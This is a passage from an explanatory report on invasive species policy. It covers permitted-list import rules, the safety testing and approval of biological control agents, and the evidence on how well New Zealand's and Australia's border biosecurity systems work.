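The argument for a permitted list rests on three premises. First, officials cannot recognise many harmful species in advance, so a prohibited list will omit them. Second, a prohibited list allows a species in until officials ban it, so delay favours the import. Third, a government can reverse a refusal but usually cannot remove an established invader.

The first premise is largely right, but it also weakens the case for a permitted list, because assessors struggle to judge the same unfamiliar species. The list protects against these species only if assessors reject them when evidence is lacking, and most of the species it then keeps out will be harmless.

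The second premise is easier to support. Suppose that a newly traded pet has a 10% chance each year of founding a wild population. If officials take six years to ban it, there is a 47% chance that it has founded one by then, compared with 10% if they take one year. Faster listing could therefore prevent much of the harm without a permitted list, provided that someone notices the danger when trade begins rather than once the animal is breeding in the wild, when even a quick ban is too late.

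Pet keepers and dealers mostly dispute the third premise. They point out that refusing an import also does harm, because it ends businesses and hobbies that may never hurt anyone. A tropical snake that escapes in Minnesota will die in the winter, so a national ban penalises careful owners in the north for a problem in Florida. This is a good reason to set rules by climate where governments can enforce them. But breeders send animals across state lines, and after the 2017 ruling a warm state has to rely largely on its own controls.

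Dealers have little financial reason to be careful on their own, because they earn money from each python while taxpayers pay to remove its descendants. Making importers pay for an assessment would shift some of that cost back to the trade. But once one company has paid to get a species approved, its competitors can import it too, so companies may never apply for some harmless species that would be popular. A government could avoid this by charging a small fee on all live imports and paying for assessments itself.

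If importers wanted to keep trading 2,000 species, and each took eight hours to assess, as plants did in the Canadian test of the Australian scoring system, the work would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years for one person. That would cost little compared with a python programme that spends $2 million a year and has no end date. But researchers have not tested any scoring system for animals as widely as the one for plants, and a full American rule with an economic analysis and public comment takes far longer than eight hours. A permitted list would be workable if regulators screened most species quickly and studied only the few disputed ones in detail.

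### Would bans drive the trade underground?

The main practical objection to a ban is smuggling. A ban can raise the price of a rare animal, and smuggled animals avoid health checks. An owner who is breaking the law may also be more likely to dump a pet than ask for help. Pablo García-Díaz and colleagues examined alien reptiles that Australians had kept illegally despite the country's strict list, and concluded in 2017 that the illegal wildlife trade is a likely source of new alien species.

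However, smuggling would defeat a ban only if illegal trade replaced most of the legal trade, or if its customers were far more careless. As an invented example, suppose that a legal trade brings in 10,000 snakes a year and owners release 1% of them, which puts 100 in the wild. If a ban leaves 200 smuggled snakes and their owners release 10%, only 20 reach the wild, a fall of 80%. A ban is less effective for animals that are easy to breed at home, because smugglers need to bring in only a few. American breeders had produced Burmese pythons for years by 2012, so the import ban probably did little to reduce the number for sale.

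### Whether trade rules allow it

A permitted list bars species that nobody has shown to be risky, so it may conflict with the World Trade Organization's sanitary and phytosanitary agreement. Supporters answer that a permitted list is an approval procedure, which the agreement allows if governments decide without undue delay. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the European Union had broken that condition by holding up approvals of genetically modified crops. A government that left applications to import unlisted species unanswered for years would face a similar complaint.

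Belgian animal dealers challenged their country's list of mammals that people may keep, because it blocked animals that were legal in other member states. In 2008 the European Court of Justice held that such a list could be lawful if the government used objective criteria, gave people an accessible way to get a species added, and refused only on the basis of a full risk assessment. These conditions make a permitted list more expensive to run, but not impossible. They also mean that a government cannot leave a species off just because it has not found time to assess it.

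### What the evidence on invasion rates shows

No countries differ mainly in their import lists, so the effects of the lists can't be compared directly. New Zealand and Australia have permitted lists, but they are also islands with unusually strict inspection. Some countries also search harder for new species than others. A lower count of new pets in the wild could result from any of these differences.

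Susan Jewell and Pam Fuller, two scientists at federal agencies, reported in 2021 that no species added to the American list before it had established in the wild had established since. This shows that early listing rarely fails, but the record probably exaggerates the benefit, because many of the listed animals would never have arrived or survived anyway. Jewell and Fuller had no comparison group of similar animals that stayed legal.

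Europe's bird trade gives better evidence. In 2005 the European Union stopped imports of wild-caught birds to keep out avian influenza. The ban covered nearly all species, whether or not anyone considered them invasive, so it resembled a permitted list with almost no species on it. Laura Cardador and colleagues studied records of alien birds in Spain and Portugal and concluded in 2019 that the ban had reduced the risk of new invasions. This is partly because wild-caught birds tend to survive better after escaping than cage-bred birds, which the ban did not affect in the same way.

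The ban may have succeeded partly by moving risk to other countries. Luís Reino and colleagues found in 2017 that the world trade in wild birds fell sharply after the ban, but that new routes opened towards North America, Africa and southern Asia. A ban in one large market therefore reduces the total number of animals traded but can increase the risk elsewhere.

### Proposals to change the default

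The United States came close to adopting a form of permitted list in 2022, when the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred animals not already in trade until the Fish and Wildlife Service found that they posed no significant risk. The bill would also have restored the ban on shipping listed species between mainland states and allowed emergency listings. Pet trade groups and reptile keepers opposed it, and Congress left the provisions out of the final law. The bill exempted animals that dealers had imported in more than minimal numbers in the previous year, so it would have had little effect on existing pets. The change to interstate shipping would probably have mattered more at first.

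Several European countries have adopted their own lists of permitted pets. The Netherlands, for example, has allowed people to acquire only 30 mammal species as pets since July 2024. The European Parliament asked for an EU-wide list in November 2022, and the Commission agreed to study whether one was needed and feasible. Such a list would require a law, which only the Commission can propose. Supporters want the list for animal welfare and public safety as well as to prevent invasions, so it might exclude some animals that could never survive outdoors in Europe and admit some that could.

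### Measures short of a ban

Licences let careful owners keep a species while officials learn who has it. They can require secure cages, and microchips that let officials trace a released animal to its owner. A licence works best before a species becomes popular. Florida's 2008 rule came after the python had spread, and existing owners could avoid it by not registering or by releasing their snakes.

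Amnesties deal with that second problem. Florida's wildlife commission takes unwanted exotic pets without requiring a permit or imposing a penalty, and passes them to adopters it has approved. Officials cannot tell how many of the owners would otherwise have released their pets, but they could get a rough idea by surveying owners anonymously in places with and without an amnesty. The scheme costs little, and one large female python can produce dozens of young, so it would be worthwhile even if it prevented only a few releases.

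Growers can sell garden plant varieties that produce little or no seed. Oregon bans the sale of ordinary butterfly bush but allows varieties that produce less than 2% of the normal amount of viable seed. A low-seed variety can still be a risk if growers sell millions of plants, so the limit should account for sales as well as fertility.

Sterility can also fail in ways that a test on one plant would miss. The Bradford pear, a popular American street tree, cannot pollinate itself and for years produced almost no fruit. Nurseries then sold other varieties of the same species, which cross-pollinated with it, and the offspring now grow wild across much of the eastern United States. Japanese knotweed in Britain is a single female clone that almost never reproduces by seed, yet it has spread across the country from fragments of its underground stems. A sterile variety is a reasonable substitute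 for a ban only if the plant does not spread from fragments and no compatible variety grows nearby.

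## How is a species tested before it is released on purpose?

Governments sometimes import an alien species and release it to control another one. Researchers can test these species before release, unlike those that arrive by accident. For species that attack weeds, the tests have a good record. Of 512 released up to 2012, reviewers found only four that had reduced populations of other plants. Some early releases against insects and other animals were much worse mistakes, often because nobody had tested the species. Some researchers now complain that approval, especially in the United States, has become so slow that it keeps out useful species.

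### Why release another alien species?

An invader often leaves behind the insects and diseases that attack it at home. In classical biological control, researchers find, import and release one of these enemies. Undark's *Is It Time for a New Era in Invasive Species Control?* (2025) describes an early success. In 1888 the American entomologist Albert Koebele found an Australian beetle that ate the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect that was ruining California's citrus groves. Scientists released the beetle near Los Angeles in April 1889, and the outbreak ended that year.

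iBiocontrol's *Classical weed biocontrol*, a guide for land managers, counts more than 540 species released against 230 weeds in 97 countries. The released species, called an agent, does not wipe out the weed. It multiplies while the weed is common and declines as its food runs short, and ideally both end up scarce. This can take 5 to 30 years.

A biological control agent spreads by itself and reaches places where no crew could spray, so people usually can't remove it after release. If it turns out to eat something other than its target, people have deliberately helped a new invader through the early stages of invasion.

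### Which plants to test

Researchers cannot test an insect on every plant in a country, so most choose plants by a method that the entomologist A. J. Wapshere set out in 1974, starting with the weed's closest relatives and working outwards. For an insect meant to attack the musk thistle, they would begin with other thistles in the same genus, then test thistles in closely related genera, more distant relatives such as artichoke and safflower, and then other members of the daisy family, such as sunflower and lettuce. They also add crops, rare native plants and plants that the insect's relatives eat.

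Related plants tend to share the chemicals and structures by which specialised insects recognise their food, and the method relies on this. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, tested this against the record of 457 agents released up to 2008. Of 132 cases in which an agent attacked a plant other than its target weed, 76% involved a plant in the same family as the weed. In most of the others, hungry insects had eaten all the weed nearby and fed briefly on whatever grew next to it. The remaining 13 cases came from five unspecialised insects released against lantana, a tropical shrub, by 1960 with little or no testing.

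### Cages, choices and fields

Testing usually begins in quarantine with a no-choice test. Researchers put the insect on a single plant species and see whether it feeds, lays eggs and produces healthy young, or starves.

The number of insects tested matters. Suppose a female lays 200 eggs and 1% of the larvae could survive on a native plant. She would leave two adults, one of them female on average, which is just enough to sustain a population. A test with 30 larvae would have a 74% chance of producing no survivors, and researchers would need about 300 larvae for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In the wild, though, predators and bad weather would kill many of the young, so a plant this poor would probably not support a population, and small tests are less risky than these figures suggest.

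In a choice test, the insect can pick between the weed and other plants. This is closer to conditions outdoors, but a strong preference for the weed is reassuring only if the weed is always available. Researchers in New Zealand relied on choice tests for a beetle that eats broom seeds, and judged that it would not attack tree lucerne, a fodder shrub. The beetle attacked it after release. Hinz and colleagues explain that a seed-eater can become active when the weed has no suitable pods, so they recommend no-choice tests.

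Cages can also make an insect look more dangerous than it is, because it may eat a plant in a cage that it would never seek out in a field. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, report that insects nearly always accept a wider range of plants in the laboratory than they use outdoors. A study of five successful American weed control agents, described in AgroPages' *Release criteria for biological weed control agents should include benefit and risk*, found that experiments generally predicted the risk to other plants correctly or overestimated it.

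Researchers therefore also look at what the insect eats in its home range. In South Africa, three leaf beetles proposed against alien nightshades could grow on eggplant in cages. But nobody had recorded them as pests of eggplant in their home range, and South Africa released them. One is now abundant and heavily damages its target weed. Hinz and colleagues know of a single attack on a private eggplant patch.

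Field surveys cannot cover plants that grow only in the new country, unless researchers plant them in the insect's home range. They also have to be thorough. Australia released a sap-sucking bug against lantana in 1995, and it attacked fiddlewood, a popular garden tree that nobody had tested. Biologists later searched more carefully in Mexico, where the bug comes from, and found it living on fiddlewood.

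Even a careful test can mislead if the released insects differ from the tested ones. New Zealand tested one population of a moth intended to control gorse, but released a mixture of two populations that fed on different plants. Outdoor conditions can also change which plants an insect will eat. A beetle that researchers had judged safe for sunflowers fed on them after pollen from its usual host landed on the leaves.

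### How often agents attacked the wrong plants

Suckling and Sforza graded the damage on a five-step scale from "minimal" to "massive" and called it significant only if a plant's population declined. Of the 512 agents, 43 had fed on other plants, and for 39 of these the damage was minimal or minor. The other four (three beetles and a moth) had reduced populations of thistles or cacti closely related to their targets.

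Hinz and colleagues found more attacks, by 60 of 457 agents (13%), partly because they also used theses, unpublished reports and researchers' own accounts. The share of agents that attacked fell from 18% of those first released by 1960 to 10% of those released from 1991 to 2008, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. The share that could live permanently on another plant fell more clearly, from 12% to 1%.

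These percentages probably make the method look somewhat safer than it is. Both reviews count every agent released, including those that died out and could not have harmed anything. In New Zealand, about 36% failed to establish. If the same share failed everywhere, the four harmful agents would be about 1.2% of those that survived, rather than 0.8%. Attacks are also easier to miss when no one surveys for them. New Zealand has recorded attacks by 8 of its 50 agents, or 16%, but researchers have systematically surveyed only 33 of them, and 8 out of 33 is 24%. Recently released agents have also had less time to cause harm. Still, a collapsing plant population is much easier to notice than a nibbled leaf, so the count of serious cases is probably close to correct.

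The table shows how well researchers had foreseen the 132 attacks that Hinz and colleagues examined.

| Before the release | Attacks |
|---|---|
| The evidence pointed to an attack | 49 |
| The evidence pointed to an attack, but researchers underestimated its extent | 21 |
| Nobody had tested the plant | 58 |
| Researchers had tested the plant and judged it safe | 4 |

Most of the unexpected attacks were on plants that researchers had left off the test list, so choosing the plants has been a weaker step than testing them. Hinz and colleagues report that tests gave false reassurance less than 1% of the time, but they divide four cases by all 1,517 releases, many of which followed little or no testing, so the figure is not the tests' error rate. The four cases also exclude some doubtful ones. Before Canada released a thistle weevil in 1990, researchers tested it on five native thistles and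 concluded that attacks were unlikely. It later attacked several native species, but the review classes this as an attack whose extent researchers underestimated, because surveys in Europe had already found the weevil on several kinds of thistle.

### The thistle weevil, the cactus moth and the cane toad

The best-known failure among agents released against weeds is another European weevil, *Rhinocyllus conicus*, whose larvae eat thistle seeds. Researchers released it in the United States in 1969 to control alien thistles in pastures. They had tested it on only one native thistle of the genus *Cirsium*, and only to see whether adults would feed. It spread to native thistles and reduced local populations of one of them, the Platte thistle. Models predict that it will also hasten the extinction of Pitcher's thistle, a legally protected species.

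Testing the larvae on native thistles would very probably have revealed the danger, and European field records already suggested it. But American rules at the time required tests only on economically important crops, and ranchers saw little value in native thistles. Tests began to cover rare native plants after Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973.

The cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, comes from South America. It cleared prickly pear from vast areas of Australia, which has no native cacti. In 1957 it was released on Caribbean islands to control native prickly pears, and from there it reached Florida, either by flying or on nursery plants. In Florida it threatens a critically endangered cactus, the only case of harm that Suckling and Sforza rate as massive. More testing on the islands would have changed little, since the release was meant to kill native cacti. An assessment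 was needed of where the moth could go next and what it would eat there. A survey of Nevis and St Kitts fifty years after the release found no extinctions.

According to the Bugwood Network, a website on invasive species, the chairman of the American panel that reviews weed agents has since said that permission to release a foreign enemy against a native weed is highly unlikely. The United States is now considering a second release, of a parasitic wasp that attacks the moth. APHIS's *Stakeholder Consultation for Proposed Environmental Release of Novel Biological Control Agents* invites comments on the wasp until 10 October 2026. There are similar questions about this release, because the United States has native moths related to the cactus moth, and the wasp might attack them too.

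Australia made a cruder mistake with the cane toad. In 1935 scientists working for the sugar industry brought about a hundred toads from Hawaii, bred them and released the young in Queensland to eat beetles that damage sugar cane. The adult beetles feed high on the cane, out of the toads' reach. The toads ate many other small animals, and their poison kills native predators such as quolls and large lizards. A pen trial with cane and beetles would have shown that the toads did not control the beetles, and feeding tests would have shown that they eat almost anything.

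iBiocontrol argues that the toad, and the mongoose that planters took to the Caribbean, have nothing to do with true classical biological control, which relies on rigorous testing. That is a fair point about how researchers work now, but a definition that leaves out untested releases will always produce a good record. The toad does show why vertebrates make poor agents, since few of them are specialised enough to eat only one pest.

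Insects and snails released to control other animals fall somewhere in between. The rosy wolfsnail, a predator that officials released in Hawaii in the 1950s, drove some native snails to extinction, and parasitic flies released against pests in New England also killed native silk moths. Testing began later in this branch of the field and is harder, because researchers have to keep the native animals alive in captivity and many native insects have not been named.

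### Who approves a release

In the United States, researchers test an imported agent in a secure quarantine building. They spend three to seven years choosing and testing an agent before they petition an advisory panel, according to *Why has it taken so long to Permit new Weed Biocontrol Agents?* (2017) by Tichenor, an APHIS official. The panel's members come mainly from federal agencies, and APHIS treats a member's silence as a lack of objection, according to its *Technical Advisory Group Charter*.

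If APHIS accepts the panel's advice to go ahead, it consults the Fish and Wildlife Service about endangered species. It then writes an environmental assessment, consults Native American tribes, takes public comments and decides whether to issue permits. Tichenor's schedule for the official steps adds up to 50 months, 24 of them for the endangered species review, in which harm to even one individual of a protected plant species can count against an agent. States then have a say. Michigan, for example, has asked for comments on whether to allow insects to control spotted knapweed at all.

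Australia passed its Biological Control Act in 1984, after beekeepers and graziers went to court to stop the release of control agents against Paterson's curse. This weed poisons livestock but is a good source of nectar. The act lets the government settle such conflicts by holding an inquiry before it declares a species a target. A control agent also needs approval from the agriculture department, on biosecurity grounds, and a place on Australia's list of permitted live imports.

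New Zealand decides on releases under the same 1996 act that covers other new species. A committee of its Environmental Protection Authority weighs the benefits of a release against the harm, after consulting the public and Māori. It can use experience from abroad. Scoop's *EPA Approves Insect Quartet To Stop Wetland Invader* reports that in 2024 the authority approved four insects against purple loosestrife, a wetland weed, and pointed out that the United States and Canada had used them for more than 30 years. A year later it approved a weevil and a rust fungus against another weed.

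### Does caution keep out useful agents?

Testing and approving one agent in the United States takes three to 15 years and costs $1 million to $2 million, according to Undark. The number of new agents released worldwide has fallen sharply in recent decades, and George Heimpel, who studies biological control at the University of Minnesota, thinks regulators may have become too risk-averse. Individual cases are better evidence of this than the overall decline, because funding and the rules for collecting organisms abroad have also changed.

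Researchers petitioned in 2012 to release a sap-sucking insect, the knotweed psyllid, against Japanese knotweed and its relatives, and APHIS cleared it in November 2020. In June 2021 APHIS received a request to release another strain of the same species, from a part of Japan whose climate better matches that of the worst-affected American regions. According to the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of a Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment* (2026), all nine public comments in 2023 supported releasing it. APHIS authorised the permits in June 2026, five years after the request.

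Other petitions have moved slowly too. Of 15 petitions in Tichenor's list that researchers filed from 2012 to 2016, three had led to permits by April 2017. One still waiting was for a weevil that attacks garlic mustard, a woodland weed. APHIS has since cleared the weevil. MITPPC's *Biological control of garlic mustard in Minnesota* draws on more than 25 years of research and describes plans for the first releases in the state.

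Delaying a release does less harm than it seems if the agent would not have worked. In a review summarised by EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, 55% of the 313 agents whose effects researchers could rate did medium, variable or heavy damage to their targets. In New Zealand, 24% gave a clear benefit. But a weed keeps spreading while officials deliberate, and herbicides can harm native plants too.

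The complaint is more convincing about paperwork than about testing. Stricter tests and rules are probably part of the reason that fewer recent agents have attacked other plants, so dropping tests would risk more such attacks. But most of the 50 months come after researchers have finished testing, and reviewing the same evidence faster would not make a release less safe. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural institute, advises consulting the panel and the endangered species officials about the plant list at the start, which could save years.

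Officials face a harder decision when an agent feeds on a rare plant in a cage but may never do so outdoors. Under a rule against any harm, they would refuse it, even if the weed it was meant to control was a greater danger to the same plant. In *A benefit–risk analysis for biological control introductions* (2024), Heimpel and colleagues propose a way to compare the two risks that gives more weight to native species that are close to extinction, useful to their ecosystems or culturally important. This is sensible, though the answer would depend on estimates that nobody can check until after the release.

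Better monitoring would improve those estimates. Kayri Havens, chief scientist at the Chicago Botanic Garden, warns that insects can evolve to eat new plants and that few programmes monitor them long enough to detect it. Heimpel replies that an insect may gradually move to a close relative of its host, but that he knows of no agent that has switched to something entirely new. Both want more surveys after release. APHIS plans to release the new knotweed psyllid gradually and monitor it, which should reveal unexpected feeding early. Early detection would protect other plants only if officials could still destroy the insects at the first sites, so the first releases should be small and far from any vulnerable relatives of the weed.

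## How well do New Zealand and Australia's border-centred systems work?

New Zealand and Australia each run import rules, inspection, pest traps and emergency responses as one national system, with most of the effort at or before the border. The best evidence that this works comes from New Zealand, where new diseases of crops and pasture plants began to arrive less often from about the 1960s and 1970s, even though imports kept growing. But new diseases of forest trees arrived more often. For Australia, the main estimate of the benefit comes from a model, and official reviewers have repeatedly found the system poorly managed.

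### How imperfect checks add up

*Invertebrate Biosecurity Challenges in High-Productivity Grassland* describes New Zealand's system as a series of stages, each meant to reduce the risk left by the one before. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 infested consignments would arrive each year without any controls. Exporters' treatments stop 80% of them, and port officers find half of the remaining 200. If trapping teams then destroy half of the populations that the other 100 start, 5% of the original risk remains.

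Multiplying the stages' miss rates like this works only if the stages fail independently. Suppose half of the 1,000 consignments carry visible insects and half carry a plant disease that isn't yet showing symptoms. Two inspections, one before export and one on arrival, each catch 80% of the insects and none of the disease. Together they miss 520 consignments, 20 with insects and all 500 with the disease. Each inspection alone would catch 40% of the consignments, so multiplying the miss rates would predict only 360. A third inspection would hardly help, but holding the plants in quarantine until symptoms appear might.

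### New Zealand's import standards, fines and levies

Under New Zealand's Biosecurity Act 1993, officers may not clear "risk goods", meaning anything that could carry a pest, unless the goods meet an import health standard. Each standard covers a type of goods and sets conditions such as treatment, origin in a pest-free area or a certificate from the exporting country. Goods that no standard covers generally cannot enter, so the rule works much like a list of permitted goods. The hull standard for ships was issued under the same act.

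The drawback is that importers have to wait for officials to write the standards. The New Zealand Government's *New AI tool to help develop biosecurity standards* (2026) acknowledges that the process has not kept pace with trade, and describes a four-month pilot in which staff use generative AI for document-heavy work while experts keep the key decisions. Faster drafting would help farmers and growers, who want new plant varieties approved sooner. But the quality of a standard depends on correctly identifying the pests that travel with the goods, and the pilot is too short to test whether that has been done.

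Air passengers must declare food, plants, animal products and used outdoor equipment. Anyone who fails to declare risk goods can receive an instant fine of NZ$400. If officers catch about one in seven of these passengers, as the exit surveys suggest, the expected fine is at most about NZ$57. That is enough to make a traveller who remembers carrying an apple throw it away. A higher fine would probably do little to stop travellers who forget, which is why airports also use signs, bins and dogs.

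Importers pay a levy on their consignments, and passengers pay one through their tickets. Both charges raise money but do little to reduce risk, because a careful importer pays the same levy as a careless one.

Inside New Zealand, contractors check nearly 8,000 traps baited with scents that attract male fruit flies, mostly around ports, airports and fruit-growing areas. A single fly triggers a search and a ban on moving fruit out of the neighbourhood. The public does much of the remaining surveillance. In a 2018 survey of 1,150 New Zealand adults, 96% considered biosecurity an important safeguard for the economy and environment, but only 2% thought of its consequences for themselves, and most saw it as the government's job (reported in Hulme, Beggs and colleagues, 2023, *Emerging advances in biosecurity to underpin human, animal, plant, and ecosystem health*).

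Industries can sign an agreement that gives them a say in emergency decisions in return for paying a share of the cost. The largest bill so far came from *Mycoplasma bovis*, a cattle disease found in 2017. The government agreed to pay 68% of the cost of trying to eradicate it, with dairy and beef farmers paying the rest. Settling the shares in advance saves time when a new pest is still confined to a few sites.

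### What "very low, but not zero" means in Australia

Australia's Biosecurity Act 2015 replaced a quarantine law from 1908. It defines the country's target as a high level of protection that reduces risk to a very low level, but not to zero. A target of zero would end most trade and travel and would be hard to defend under the WTO's sanitary agreement.

In its analyses of plant imports, the agriculture department applies this phrase using a matrix. Analysts judge how likely a pest is to enter, establish and spread as a result of a year's trade, and how much harm it would do. If the combined risk exceeds "very low", the importer must take measures to reduce it.

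| Harm if the pest settles | Highest likelihood Australia accepts | Approximate chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Up to 30% |
| Moderate | Very low | Up to 5% |
| High | Extremely low | Up to 0.1% |
| Extreme | Negligible | Up to one in a million |

The limits apply to each pest on each type of import, so the risks accumulate. If 100 high-harm pests each had a 0.1% chance of settling in a given year, the chance of at least one settling would be 9.5% in one year and 63% over ten years. A country can therefore meet its target for every pest and still expect a serious invasion from time to time.

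Some goods may enter freely, others need a permit with conditions, and a few are banned. Many of the checks happen abroad. Exporters in countries with the brown marmorated stink bug must treat certain goods, such as vehicles and machinery, during the season when the bug shelters in them, and Australia registers the companies allowed to do the treatment. The Inspector-General of Biosecurity's *Current reviews* also lists audits of pre-export horse quarantine in Singapore and Japan. Within Australia, private warehouses and freight companies can carry out some checks under approved arrangements.

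The department developed the Risk-Return Resource Allocation model to divide money between measures. It combines estimates of how often groups of pests arrive on each pathway, how well each control works and how much damage the pests would do. Managers can then estimate how much risk would remain if they moved money from, say, inspecting mail to checking containers. The results are only as reliable as the estimates of how well the controls work, which is difficult to measure.

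### Plant diseases in New Zealand since 1881

The most careful test of either system is a study of fungi and similar microbes that attack plants. In *Import volumes and biosecurity interventions shape the arrival rate of fungal pathogens*, Sikes, Bufford and colleagues (2018) used 6,691 disease records from 1881 to 2012, covering 131 alien plant species grown in New Zealand. They counted 466 pathogens first found in the country on one of these plants.

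To allow for changes in search effort, Sikes and colleagues estimated arrivals and discoveries separately. They assumed that each record's chance of being a new species equals the share of arrived species that are still undiscovered. If 500 species have arrived and 50 are undiscovered, each record has a 10% chance of being a new species, and 60 records should produce about six discoveries. They worked backwards from the actual records and discoveries to estimate arrivals. They concluded that another 55 species were probably present but undetected, with a plausible range of 30 to 85.

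This assumption is somewhat optimistic. Scientists record common diseases repeatedly, but a rare one on a few trees may go unnoticed for decades, so the number still undetected is probably higher than estimated. The corrected figure is still much better than an uncorrected one.

Arrivals rose along with imports until about 1980 and then levelled off at roughly six species a year, although imports and passenger numbers kept growing quickly. There were large differences between types of plant within this total.

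| Host plants | New diseases arriving | Related imports since 1960 | Controls aimed at the main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | Falling since shortly before the 1970s | Rising | International seed certification from 1967 |
| Crops | Falling since about the 1970s | Rising | International seed certification from 1967 |
| Fruit trees | Steady or rising slightly | Rising | Quarantine of live plants after entry, from the 1990s |
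| Forestry | Rising | Falling | Timber inspection from 1949, mostly for insects |

Sikes and colleagues attribute the contrast to biosecurity. New Zealand set up a plant quarantine service in 1952 and a stronger port inspection service in 1962, and most crop and pasture plants arrive as seed, which certification covers. Better airport checks cannot explain the early fall, which began decades before airports introduced X-ray machines and dogs from 1996. Officials estimated that the share of passengers' risk goods detected then rose from 55% to at least 95%.

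The main rival explanation is that the diseases most likely to travel had already arrived. Sikes and colleagues reply that only about a third of the world's known pests and pathogens of New Zealand's crops are present there. But the remaining ones may travel less easily than those that came first. The forestry result could also partly reflect timing. Scientists first recorded diseases on pasture and crop plants in about 1921 on average, and on forest trees in 1949, so the trees may be at an earlier point in the same process. Surveys have declined since about 2000, which makes the most recent estimates very uncertain.

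Controls on seed probably reduced arrivals, but the study doesn't show by how much. Forestry diseases rose as timber imports fell, which suggests that the diseases come by another route, and Sikes and colleagues suspect wood packaging. Heat treatment of wood packaging became an international rule only in 2002, too late for any effect to show up clearly in these data.

The evidence on insects is thinner. According to *New data on the aphid (Hemiptera, Aphididae) fauna of New Caledonia*, an earlier study found that the rate of new aphids settling in New Zealand had fallen sharply by 2002, probably because of checks at ports of entry. A decline in one group over a few years could also be due to chance, and nobody seems to have corrected these counts for search effort as Sikes and colleagues did for fungi.

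### Is Australia's system worth A$314 billion?

Aaron Dodd and colleagues at the University of Melbourne estimated the value of Australia's system with a computer model that simulates how pests and diseases arrive, spread and damage farms, the environment and other assets, with and without the system. *An ounce of biosecurity prevention is worth two pounds of cure* (Dodd, 2020) estimates that the system avoids A$314 billion in damage over 50 years, with an average return of 30 to 1. This implies a cost of about A$10.5 billion over the same period.

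The University of Melbourne's *Dollar value put on Australia's biosecurity system* values the assets at risk at A$251.5 billion a year, or A$5.7 trillion over 50 years. Fifty years at the annual figure would total A$12.6 trillion, so the model must discount later years heavily. The avoided damage is about 5.5% of the A$5.7 trillion, which is plausible, but much of that total depends on pricing things that nobody sells, such as native forests.

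The result also depends on what the model assumes would happen in Australia without the system. If the government stopped all its checks, exporters might still treat some goods and farmers would spend more on protecting their land. A model that leaves out these reactions will exaggerate the benefit. The model also needs figures for how well current controls work, so it isn't independent evidence that they work.

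Additional spending can return much less than the average of 30 to 1. Suppose a programme spends A$100 million and avoids A$3 billion in damage, but its first A$50 million avoids A$2.9 billion of that. The second A$50 million then returns only 2 to 1, and spending beyond that might return less than it costs. In a CEBRA research webinar, Dodd described a follow-up project to estimate these marginal returns and whether shifting money between measures would raise the total value. These estimates would be more useful than the average return to a government that already has a system.

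CEBRA, the university's biosecurity research centre, has since become more cautious about the totals. Its *Platform improvements, and the value of pre-border, post-border and marine biosecurity* describes the 2021 model's estimate of nearly A$250 billion over 30 years as outdated, because that version lacked a valuation of marine biosecurity and up-to-date estimates of pest damage.

### The pests that got through

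In June 2022, officers found varroa mites, parasites that kill honeybee colonies, in hives kept at the port of Newcastle, north of Sydney, to give early warning of pests. Australia had been the last major honey-producing country without the mite. But within days officers found infested colonies hundreds of kilometres inland. They destroyed about 30,000 hives before governments and industry abandoned eradication in September 2023. New Zealand has had the mite since 2000.

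Red fire ants show how expensive a late discovery can be. Australia found them in Brisbane in 2001, probably years after they arrived. Eradication teams have since eliminated outbreaks at several ports, where the colonies were few and close together. The ants around Brisbane have kept spreading despite efforts to eradicate them, and they crossed into New South Wales in 2023. Governments committed A$593 million to the eradication programme for the four years to 2027.

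New Zealand's traps have done better against fruit flies. In 2015 they detected a small breeding population of Queensland fruit flies in Auckland, which officials eradicated that year. In early 2025 they caught one male oriental fruit fly in each of two Auckland suburbs, and searches found no breeding population. Hornets are harder to detect because no comparable lure attracts them reliably. Two male yellow-legged hornets, the species that reached Britain in 2016, turned up in Auckland in 2025, and officials found queens and nests there later that year.

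The few invasions that have occurred show that both countries depend heavily on finding a pest within its first generations, which is easier with fruit flies than with mites inside a hive. Neither system has necessarily failed, since the target allows for some invasions.

### What auditors and inspectors found

Australia's Inspector-General of Biosecurity, an independent official, reviews how the agriculture department manages biosecurity. The role grew out of the 2007 escape of horse flu from a quarantine station. The national audit office also examines the department. According to InDaily Qld's *Shut the gate* (2021), the office called the department's compliance work "largely inappropriate" in 2021 and criticised the lack of plans or targets for what regulation should achieve.

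The Inspector-General reached a similar verdict that year, and the next holder of the office found little improvement. *Maturity of the department's biosecurity regulatory system* (Inspector-General of Biosecurity, 2025) rates most of the system as still "developing" and attributes this to unfinished reforms. The department dropped its 2021–2025 plan after about a year. It opened an office to improve its regulation in July 2024 and closed it ten months later.

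The Inspector-General of Biosecurity's *Review of the implementation of the IGB recommendations* (2025) covers 246 recommendations published since 2016. The department said it had implemented 178 and was still working on 68. All 16 recommendations from two newer reviews, not included in that count, were also open. The open recommendations included 12 of 13 on khapra beetle, a pest of stored grain, 11 of 14 on *Xylella*, a bacterium that kills olive trees and vines, and 9 of 14 on X-ray machines and detector dogs.

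The Inspector-General did not check whether the completed recommendations had achieved anything. These reviews also focus more on management than on results, so they cannot show whether more pests are arriving. Most worryingly, they imply that the department may not notice if its controls get worse.

### Disputes over money and new laws

Australia pays for biosecurity from taxes, charges on importers and others who use its services, and emergency funds. In 2024 the government proposed adding a levy on farmers, foresters and fishers. According to the parliamentary tracker OPAX's *Biosecurity Amendment (Improving Operational Efficiency) Bill 2026* (2026), farm groups objected that importers create most of the risk, and the bills lapsed. Farmers gain from keeping pests out, but they already share the cost of responding to pests that affect their industries. A charge on risky imports would also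 give importers a reason to change what they bring in, which a levy on farmers would not.

The current charges are in dispute too. ANAO's *Cost Recovery for Biosecurity in the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry* (2026) found their administration "partly effective" and made six recommendations, which the department accepted at least in principle, according to the Freight & Trade Alliance's *ANAO audit highlights need for transparent and equitable biosecurity cost recovery*. Beef Central's *Audit finds DAFF unable to show biosecurity charges align with minimum efficient cost* reports that the charges had raised more than the services cost for three years, and that the surplus for 2025–26 had reached A$21.3 million by April. In *Over-charged, over-regulated and over it*, the livestock exporters' chief executive, Harvey-Sutton (2026), argued that exporters could no longer trust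 the department to set charges fairly. Exporters benefit from lower charges, but the department will struggle to raise charges when it needs to if it cannot justify them.

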